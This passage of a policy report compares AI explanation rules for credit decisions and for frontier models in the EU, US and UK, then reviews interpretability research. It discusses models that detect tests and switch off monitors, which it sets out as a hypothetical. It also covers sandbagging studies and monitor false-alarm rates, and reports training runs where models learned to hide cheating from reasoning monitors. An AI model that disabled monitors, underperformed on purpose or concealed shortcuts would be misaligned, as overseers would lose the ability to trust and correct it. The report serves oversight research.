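The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026), and an undated page, ICO's *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" as the publication date for the final version. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (Information Commission's Office, 2026) still described the new body's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

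A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also in preparation. The regulator promised that it would cover transparency and explainability, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The code would carry more weight than ordinary guidance because the regulator takes statutory codes into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

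The applicant in England can also still use the UK version of the right that CK relied on, which has similar wording about the logic involved. British courts don't have to follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because it came after the UK left the EU's legal system, but they may take it into account.

### What each explanation has to get right

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
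| What the applicant receives | The principal reasons, such as "income" | An intelligible account of the procedure, perhaps with a counterfactual | An explanation of the decision and, on request, a human review |
| What must be accurate | The factors actually scored | The procedure and principles actually applied | How the bank reached this decision, under the draft guidance |
| What the bank may leave out | How or why a factor counted | The full formula | Proof that it has verified the result |
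| If a loan officer makes the decision | The bank must still give reasons | The GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 may | The four safeguards do not apply if the officer's involvement was meaningful |

The Court of Justice set the most demanding standard by requiring an explanation of the procedure applied. An accurate list of factors can still give a false impression of how a model combines them. Suppose a neural network penalises heavy card use only when an applicant's income is low. An American bank could give "card use" and "income" as its reasons without mentioning the connection, but an Austrian bank would probably have to explain it, since it is part of the procedure the network applied.

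The UK rules depend less on the explanation, because a reviewer may correct a bad decision even if the bank explained it badly. But a wrong explanation can still undermine the review. If the bank wrongly tells the applicant that income was the problem, the applicant will probably send payslips and leave out evidence about the card balance that might have changed the reviewer's mind.

### Who would notice a false explanation

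An explanation can mislead and still satisfy the law, as the two American methods show, but not if it names the wrong factor. Suppose the bank's neural network refused the applicant mainly because of card use, but a SHAP chart led the bank to cite income. In Ohio, the bank would have left out a principal reason. In Austria, it would have failed to explain the procedure it actually applied, and in England, how it reached the decision. The bank would have breached its duty in all three places, perhaps without knowing it.

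An applicant is unlikely to find out whether the lender's stated reason is accurate, because they see only one decision and can't run the model. If the lender cited low income, and the applicant reapplied with a higher income and was refused again, that would prove little. Low income could have been the main reason for the first refusal even if earning more wasn't enough to change the result.

CK's case was unusual because the explanation contradicted the decision. Her score indicated very good credit, yet she was refused over a payment of €10 a month, so something was clearly wrong. Even so, more than five years passed between the first court's ruling in her favour and the Court of Justice's judgment, which the Vienna court then still had to apply.

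Regulators can demand information that an applicant cannot get, but they first need a reason to investigate. In June, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported that critics accused the UK regulator of ignoring thousands of complaints and were threatening legal action. If the critics are right, a complaint that an explanation merely seems doubtful is unlikely to lead the regulator to inspect the model. In the EU, Rijo links an €825 million fine against Uber to automated decisions under Article 22. Authorities can establish from a firm's procedures that no person took part in a decision, but they have to test the model to discover that a plausible explanation is false.

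If an applicant sues a US lender, the applicant's lawyers can seek internal documents about the model and the method for choosing the stated reasons. These documents could expose a false explanation, but few people would sue over a notice that looked normal.

The bank is in the best position to find the error. It could take 1,000 refusal notices that gave income as the main reason and rerun each application with a higher income, then with each other factor improved instead. If, in 300 cases, better card use raised the score far more than higher income did, the bank would have good grounds to suspect that those notices named the wrong reason. It would need to avoid unrealistic combinations of inputs. It would also need to choose the size of each improvement carefully, for the same reason that the benchmark matters in the scorecard.

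None of the three laws explicitly requires this test. The ECB's yearly review of explanation tools comes closest, but it covers only capital models. A US examiner could act on the inaccurate notices themselves if someone discovered them.

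## Rules for the most capable models and what they ask about model internals

The authorities that oversee the most capable general-purpose models want to know whether they could be dangerous. These large language models write code, read documents and operate other software. Their developers have to judge how they will behave in tasks that nobody has given them yet, whereas a bank that refuses a loan knows which decision is in dispute and can check its reasons by rerunning the application.

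Suppose a developer gives its model 1,000 tasks in which it could switch off a program that monitors it, and the model never does. If those tasks are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model handling ten million such tasks a day would switch off the monitor 30,000 times. The tasks also may not be a fair sample, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

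Researchers might find a pattern of activity inside the network that appears when the model seems to detect a test. If they suppressed the pattern and the model then switched off the monitor in 40 of the 1,000 tasks, the developer would have good reason to doubt its earlier result. No rule in the EU, the US or the UK expressly requires a developer to run this experiment. The rules differ in who could insist on it and who would have to act on the result.

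### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms arising from the models' capabilities. Most of these providers have signed a voluntary code on how to do so. In the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. When a signatory releases a model, it gives the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable.

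A company can comply with the Act without following the Code, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information.

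Several provisions in the chapter concern a model's internals, its written reasoning (the "chain of thought") or its propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do). The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter, and "explainability" appears once.

| Provision | Subject | Status for a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | State-of-the-art tests of capabilities, propensities, affordances (such as access to tools) "and/or" effects | Required, though not every test must cover propensities |
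| Measure 4.1 | Risk tiers | Must use capabilities, may add propensities |
| Measure 7.1 | High-level description of propensities in the Model Report | Required |
| Appendix 3.2 | Techniques to reduce the risk that a model deceives its evaluators | Required; the examples include fine-tuning and prompt engineering, but not examining internals |
| Appendix 3.4 | Evaluators' access to activations, gradients, raw outputs and chains of thought | Required "as appropriate" |
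| Appendix 3.5 | Evaluation by qualified outsiders | Required, with two exceptions |
| Measure 3.5 | Outsiders' access after release to chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards | Required, unless the model is about as safe as an accepted earlier one |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring hidden chains of thought after release | Example |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings" | Example |
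| Measure 5.1 | Making chains of thought more transparent; removing training data that could make them unfaithful | Examples |
| Measure 7.5 | Reporting that chains of thought have become harder to read | Example |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of explainability | Listed as a possible source of risk |
| Measure 9.2 | Root cause of a serious incident, including what contributed to the model's outputs | Required |
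| Measure 10.1 | Detailed description of the model's architecture | Required, and kept for at least 10 years; the AI Office receives it on request |

Appendix 3.4 of the Code matters most for mechanistic work. Activations are the numbers a network produces internally as it processes an input, and gradients show how small changes inside the network would affect its output. An evaluator needs to read activations to find the pattern linked to a model recognizing a test, and to change them to suppress that pattern. The Code mentions access to activations but not the ability to change them.

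It is also unclear how firm the duty to provide access is. The glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. Activations follow that word, so a signatory should need a reason to withhold them. But "as appropriate" and "and/or" in the same sentence let a signatory argue that chains of thought are enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the items as examples of adequate access. That reading suits developers, but it gives the glossary's definition little effect.

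Outside evaluators should receive the same access as the developer's own team. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for them as a way to reduce the conflicts of interest that arise when a company reviews its own product. A signatory may go without outside evaluators if its model is about as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

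### Could the Code already require interpretability evidence?

Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, which the glossary defines as being at the forefront of research and going beyond accepted best practice. If examining a model's internals became the leading way to detect whether it deceives its evaluators, signatories would arguably have to do it, even if the Code did not change. The AI Office could also ask signatories to justify the methods they chose.

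A developer could object that the Code lists many kinds of evaluation, including benchmarks, simulations and adversarial testing, but not interpretability, and that researchers still disagree about how reliable mechanistic methods are. Both points have some force today, but the list contains only examples, and the disagreement may not last.

A developer that offers a mechanistic finding as an evaluation has to meet the Code's standard of rigour. The result must be accurate in the test setting, a reasonable guide to behaviour elsewhere, and reproducible. The glossary suggests ways to show this, such as using large enough samples, controlling for confounding variables, repeating runs under different conditions, and giving the AI Office the data and code.

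A good control for the suppression experiment would be to suppress a random pattern of similar strength. If the model also switched off the monitor in 40 tasks with the random pattern suppressed, the researchers might have just damaged the network, and the original pattern might have no particular connection to recognising tests. The Code does not prescribe this control, but an evaluator could justify asking for it under the requirement of rigour. Neither the US guidance for bank models nor the ECB's guide suggests comparable ways to check an explanation.

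The glossary's example of reasoning traces includes the condition that they faithfully represent the model's inner workings, but the chapter does not explain how to check this. An evaluator could compare what the model wrote with what happened inside the network, so mechanistic evidence might be useful even to a developer that relies mainly on written reasoning.

A model's propensities affect the final decision less than its capabilities do. Signatories must define their risk tiers by what a model can do, and may also include what it tends to do. The suppression result would not necessarily move the model into a higher tier, but the developer would have to consider it when estimating the probability of harm and setting a safety margin.

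The Code comes closest to requiring an explanation of a particular output when it requires developers to analyse serious incidents. If an agent running on the model deleted a hospital's records, the developer would have to report which outputs led to the deletion and what contributed to those outputs. Reporting the inputs and the safeguards that failed would probably be enough, since the Code lists no other contributing factors.

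### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can demand information and access, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. For a large company, the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover, as it is for credit-scoring systems. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical dialogue with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for when dialogue is not enough.

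The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

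The Commission's access rights go further than those of the Code's evaluators. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may request a model's weights and the means to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". On a natural reading, that covers suppressing a pattern of activity and watching what the model does next. The Commission may also request every level of access the provider's employees have, and may require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

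European Commission's *Article 92*, the Act's provision on evaluations, allows the Commission to evaluate a model only where the information a provider has supplied is insufficient to assess compliance, or where the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Act then lets the Commission require mitigation if the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk. That wording does not specify what kind of evidence would meet the threshold. In urgent cases the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, but it first needs a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act.

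Staffing may limit the AI Office more than the law does. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Commission can appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. This rule protects independence but may exclude some of the people who know most about these models' internals.

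### California and New York: publish and be accurate

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to bring it close to California's law, will impose similar duties from January 2027.

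Neither law sets a standard of evidence. A developer must describe how it takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice, but it chooses its own tests. One company could judge the risk low after examining the model's activations and another after asking the model a few hundred test questions, and both could comply. Readers would have to decide which assessment was more convincing.

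SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own published framework. If a company promised to examine activations before each release and then failed to do so, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law may discourage ambitious promises about interpretability, because a company that promised only to test outputs would face no such risk. However, publishing the frameworks lets customers and critics see which companies have made such promises.

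California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could honestly publish a weak mechanistic study if the developer described the study's weaknesses.

Evidence about model internals could also matter in incident reporting. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws count as incidents some cases in which a model uses deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. If a model reports to its operator that a monitoring program is running when it is not, the model may have made a mistake, or it may have represented the program's true state internally and reported something else. A mechanistic finding could help a developer distinguish the two, but neither law requires the developer to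 look for one.

Publishing a safety framework is now a common element of otherwise different rules, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on both the EU Code and SB 53 for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A developer can therefore use much of the same document for both, even though the EU version goes to an authority for assessment and the California version is published for the public to read.

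### The federal bills

No federal law of this kind exists, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, a change from the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July. That version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*.

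| Proposal | Who would test the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Set safety standards and block a release |

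The SAFE AI Act would offer the best opportunity to examine model internals, because government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. However, those evaluators could still spend all their time running benchmarks. Whether they examined internals would depend more on their instructions and technical access than on their location.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow and specify levels of "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three proposals but criticise its timetable, because most measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

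The executive branch has meanwhile acted without a statute. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump signed an order in June that set up voluntary evaluations and early government access to frontier models. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors will learn only as much about a model's internals as the developers' grant of access allows.

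### United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models itself. It is part of a government department, not a regulator, and has no statutory power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Developers give it access by agreement, often before release. It focuses on systems likely to match or exceed the most capable ones available, and argues that a state body can test them using national security information that other evaluators lack.

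When testing is done by agreement, a developer may speak more freely because the testers cannot fine it, and the institute can try new methods without first writing them into a rule. But the developer can also decide how much the testers see. If it offers only the interface its customers use, the testers cannot examine the model's activations.

The institute has studied what access to internals would add. In December 2025, its researchers and outside collaborators published *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al.), on models that hide their abilities during tests. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify the underperforming ones by studying the models' outputs, examining their internals or training them further.

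The second team could not reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose. Methods that used only outputs failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, showed more promise, but behaviours the first team had trained into the models could make the probes' results misleading. Further training consistently brought out the hidden abilities, even with a single correct demonstration of the task. It sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so improvement alone does not prove that a model was hiding abilities.

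These results support giving evaluators access to internals, because the output-only methods had a clear blind spot. They also count against accepting a clean probe result as proof that a model is honest. The practical advice was to use training to bring out a model's full abilities, which requires deeper access than a chat window provides but not an explanation of how the model works.

### What a mechanistic finding could change

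Suppose the developer has run the suppression experiment, with proper controls, and the model switched off the monitor in 40 of 1,000 tasks.

In the EU, a signatory would have to include the result in its Model Report, because it must report every evaluation result relevant to understanding a systemic risk. If it had already released the model, it would probably have to update the report, since the finding casts doubt on whether the original test predicts behaviour in real use. The AI Office could question the signatory's justification, demand access and repeat the experiment. The signatory could reply that suppressing the pattern had created a model nobody would use, and the AI Office would need staff or experts able to judge that reply.

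In California, the finding would belong in the published summary if it formed part of the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. If the developer knew about the 40 cases and still wrote that its model never interferes with monitoring, it would risk a penalty for a misleading statement. It would have nothing to disclose if it had never run the experiment, which gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to prefer not to run such experiments. The EU Code partly addresses this, because the AI Office can object that a company's methods fall short of the state of the art.

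In the UK, the institute's researchers might find the pattern themselves if the developer let them examine and alter the model's activations. They could then judge the evidence directly instead of relying on a company's summary, and warn the developer and ministers before release. The institute would have no power to stop the developer from releasing the model anyway.

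## Experiments on whether mechanistic explanations hold up

A developer that links a pattern of activity in a model to the model recognising that it is being tested is making a causal claim. How far a reviewer should believe that claim depends on how the researchers found the pattern. Some mechanistic interpretability methods show only that a network contains certain information, while others show that changing one part of the network changed the output in the cases tested. Very few methods come close to fully explaining a behaviour.

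### Five methods on a tiny network

A hypothetical network can switch off a program that monitors it. It has two inputs: T is 1 if the task looks like a test, and G is 1 if the monitor is getting in the way of the task. Neurons A and B both copy T, and neuron C copies G. The output is C − A, and the network switches off the monitor when the output is 1. Neuron B has no effect.

| T (looks like a test) | G (monitor in the way) | A | B | C | Output | Switches off the monitor? |
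|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

The network misbehaves only when there is something to gain and no sign of a test, so a developer whose tests all looked like tests would find nothing wrong.

To train a probe, the researcher labels some runs "test" and others "not a test", and a simple classifier learns to use the neurons' values to tell them apart. A probe that read only neuron B would be right every time, even though B does nothing. Its accuracy would show a correlation, which means that the network contains the information, whether or not the network uses it.

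Activation patching tests whether part of a network's activity causes its output by copying that activity from one run into another. In the bottom row of the table, the network leaves the monitor alone. If the researcher reruns that case but replaces A's value with the 0 from the second row, the output rises to 1 and the network switches off the monitor. Doing the same with B changes nothing, so A made the difference in this pair of runs. In the third row, where the monitor isn't in the way, the same change to A would not make the network switch it off.

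Steering adds a fixed amount to an activity value instead of copying the value from another run. Subtracting 1 from A also makes the network misbehave in the bottom row. But in the top row, the same subtraction sets A to −1, the output becomes 1, and the network switches off the monitor even though this gains nothing. A is never −1 in normal use, so this result shows what the researcher can make the network do, which may differ from what it would do without intervention.

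A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of candidate concepts, using only a few at a time. Here it might rewrite the bottom row's activity (1, 1, 1) as "test" (1, 1, 0) plus "monitor in the way" (0, 0, 1). This describes the activity well, but the "test" concept includes neuron B, which doesn't affect the output, because B always fires with A. To learn whether a concept affects the output, the researcher still has to intervene on it.

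A circuit is a part of the network that produces the behaviour, together with an account of what each piece does. Here, A detects tests, C detects an opportunity, and the output subtracts one from the other. The circuit is a full account of this network because it gives the right answer without B in all four rows, which cover every possible input. A language model has too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers test a circuit on a selection of prompts.

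### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit fits perfectly, other circuits may fit just as well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either check succeeds.

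Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 reproduced the behaviour perfectly. They then looked for logical steps that matched the activity of each neuron in those circuits, and found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Most of these were incompatible with one another.

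The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so the search did not single out one explanation.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

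These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Another limitation is that running a circuit on its own shows it is sufficient for the behaviour, but not that the full network depends on it.

If the output in the earlier example were instead C minus the larger of A and B, a circuit that uses only A would fit all four rows, and so would a circuit that uses only B. Disabling A to stop the network from recognising tests would then change nothing, because B alone would keep the output the same. Patching A alone would also have no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that A plays no part.

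A reviewer needs a unique explanation for some claims but not for others. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over interventions that may misrepresent how a network works by activating dormant pathways, which play no role in normal use. Defenders of one such method replied that researchers can still use its explanations to predict and control the model. That's a reasonable defence if a developer claims only that suppressing a pattern made its model switch off the monitor in 40 of 1,000 tasks. It's not enough if the developer claims to have found *the* mechanism by which the model recognises tests, or to have removed it.

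### Finding structure in noise

A probe that reads 4,096 neurons can normally sort 100 prompts perfectly even if someone labeled them by tossing a coin, because it has far more adjustable weights than examples. This is easy to catch by testing the probe on new prompts, where it will be right only about half the time. Sparse autoencoders are harder to check because nobody knows in advance which concepts they should find.

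Researchers often score candidate concepts automatically. A language model reads passages where a concept is active and writes a description of it. Given only that description, a language model then judges whether the words marked in other passages are the ones where the concept is active. A high score suggests that the concept is real and the description is accurate.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared automated interpretability scores for Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and for versions whose learned weights had been replaced with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on both and scored a sample of 100 concepts from each autoencoder. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. In a control where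 each word received a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

The control suggests that the apparent concepts came from the text. A random network still gives the same word the same code each time, so an autoencoder can find a "concept" that is active only on that word. A description of that concept will be correct, but it reveals nothing that the network has learned.

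Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not capture. In the trained models, concepts in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they were more abstract. In the random models, they mostly responded to only one or a few words. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the usual scores than against every concept that an autoencoder finds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more damaging test, in which autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known true features in synthetic data.

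### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

An imperfect method can still be useful if it does a job better than the alternatives. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts the detectors had not been trained on. Simple linear probes did better and used much less compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

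*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes a similar experience. The researchers kept getting promising results from sparse autoencoders, but the advantage kept disappearing when they looked hard for a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, which makes the negative result more convincing.

Sparse autoencoders have uses beyond detection, however. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher has to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it. An autoencoder might find a concept that nobody had thought of, and a comparison on a known task doesn't measure that ability. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team nonetheless moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards specific safety problems where it could measure progress.

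### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought individual neurons were too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, since many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

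By late 2026 several groups were questioning this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activity about as sparsely as autoencoders do, needing only a few to be active at a time. In October Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its early evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share.

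Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used older models and tools. Cammarata warns that the new figure depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one calls "one thing".

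That second choice is a problem because a determined person can find something in common between almost any two inputs. The V-shape explanation is convincing only if it predicts the neuron's response to new images, such as a V that belongs to neither a cat nor a car.

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire did test predictions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents study neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and describe each in words. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched neurons off, replacing their strong activity with values simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They also wrote passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion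 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The last result is the most impressive, because a vague description would be little help in writing such a passage. The 95% is less impressive because, if a neuron responds to Colorado, it is easy to tell a passage about Denver from random text. A better test would use passages about Utah.

Anthropic published supporting evidence on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

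In a companion study on using neurons for safety work, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also tested methods for "unlearning", which is supposed to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of these methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This is a good argument for looking inside models, because a developer that only asked the model questions could believe the knowledge was gone.

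Critics doubt that being able to interpret individual neurons means understanding the whole model. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%, but all their sparsity figures come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold.

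The model that Tigges and colleagues studied still needed 320 neurons in a layer for a single token. At that rate, a model with 40 layers would use 12,800 neurons per token, and a reader could not tell from correct labels alone how they combine to produce an answer.

*Media Monitor* also reports two sceptical responses to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work internally. Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that readings of neurons depend on the prompts tested, and that the dangerous behaviour may appear on prompts nobody has tried.

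In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published ten days after the neuron studies, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's main interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully explain neural networks and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months. This work includes monitors that read a model's internal activity.

### How often an alarm is right

A monitor like this can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a probe that catches 95% of bad outputs and flags 1% of good ones will be wrong in about 91% of its alarms.

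| Out of 100,000 outputs | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad | 95 | 5 |
| 99,900 good | 999 | 98,901 |

The probe raises 1,094 alarms, and 95 of them are right:

P(bad | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087, or about 9%.

The developer may see a much higher share of correct alarms before release. If half the outputs in its test set are bad, about 99% of the same probe's alarms will be right. A reviewer should ask how common bad outputs were in the test and how common they are likely to be in use. At ten million outputs a day, the probe would raise about 109,000 alarms a day, too many for people to read.

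A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it will confirm about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 90% of the confirmed alarms will be right. But if it is another probe on the same activity, both may flag the same harmless outputs, and the second check could add almost nothing.

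The absence of an alarm is more informative, lowering the chance that an output is bad from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000 if the 95% figure is right. That figure is hard to establish for rare behaviour. If the developer had only 20 known bad outputs to test on and the probe caught 19, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%.

### The model's written reasoning

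A reviewer could sort true alarms from false ones by reading what the model wrote while it worked. This evidence competes with mechanistic findings. It takes few resources to collect, it comes with each task, and people can read it without training in neural networks. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a monitor reading the written reasoning of a model like o3-mini could catch it cheating on coding tasks far more effectively than a monitor that saw only its actions and outputs. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was capable enough to serve as the monitor.

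OpenAI found that lightly penalising models in training when their reasoning mentioned cheating could improve their behaviour, but that too much of this penalty taught them to cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Google reported a similar effect in October 2026 in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

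If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 112 to 459. Anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would still have seen a large improvement.

In a similar run, Google no longer based the penalty on the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

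Written reasoning may become weaker evidence even without such a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar view from its own pre-release tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

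Internal activity has an advantage here because a probe can detect a shortcut that the model doesn't mention. But if a developer penalised the model each time a probe flagged a shortcut, training might teach the model to avoid being flagged, just as it taught Google's model to avoid certain words. In either case, the reviewer needs to know whether the developer used the evidence as a training target.

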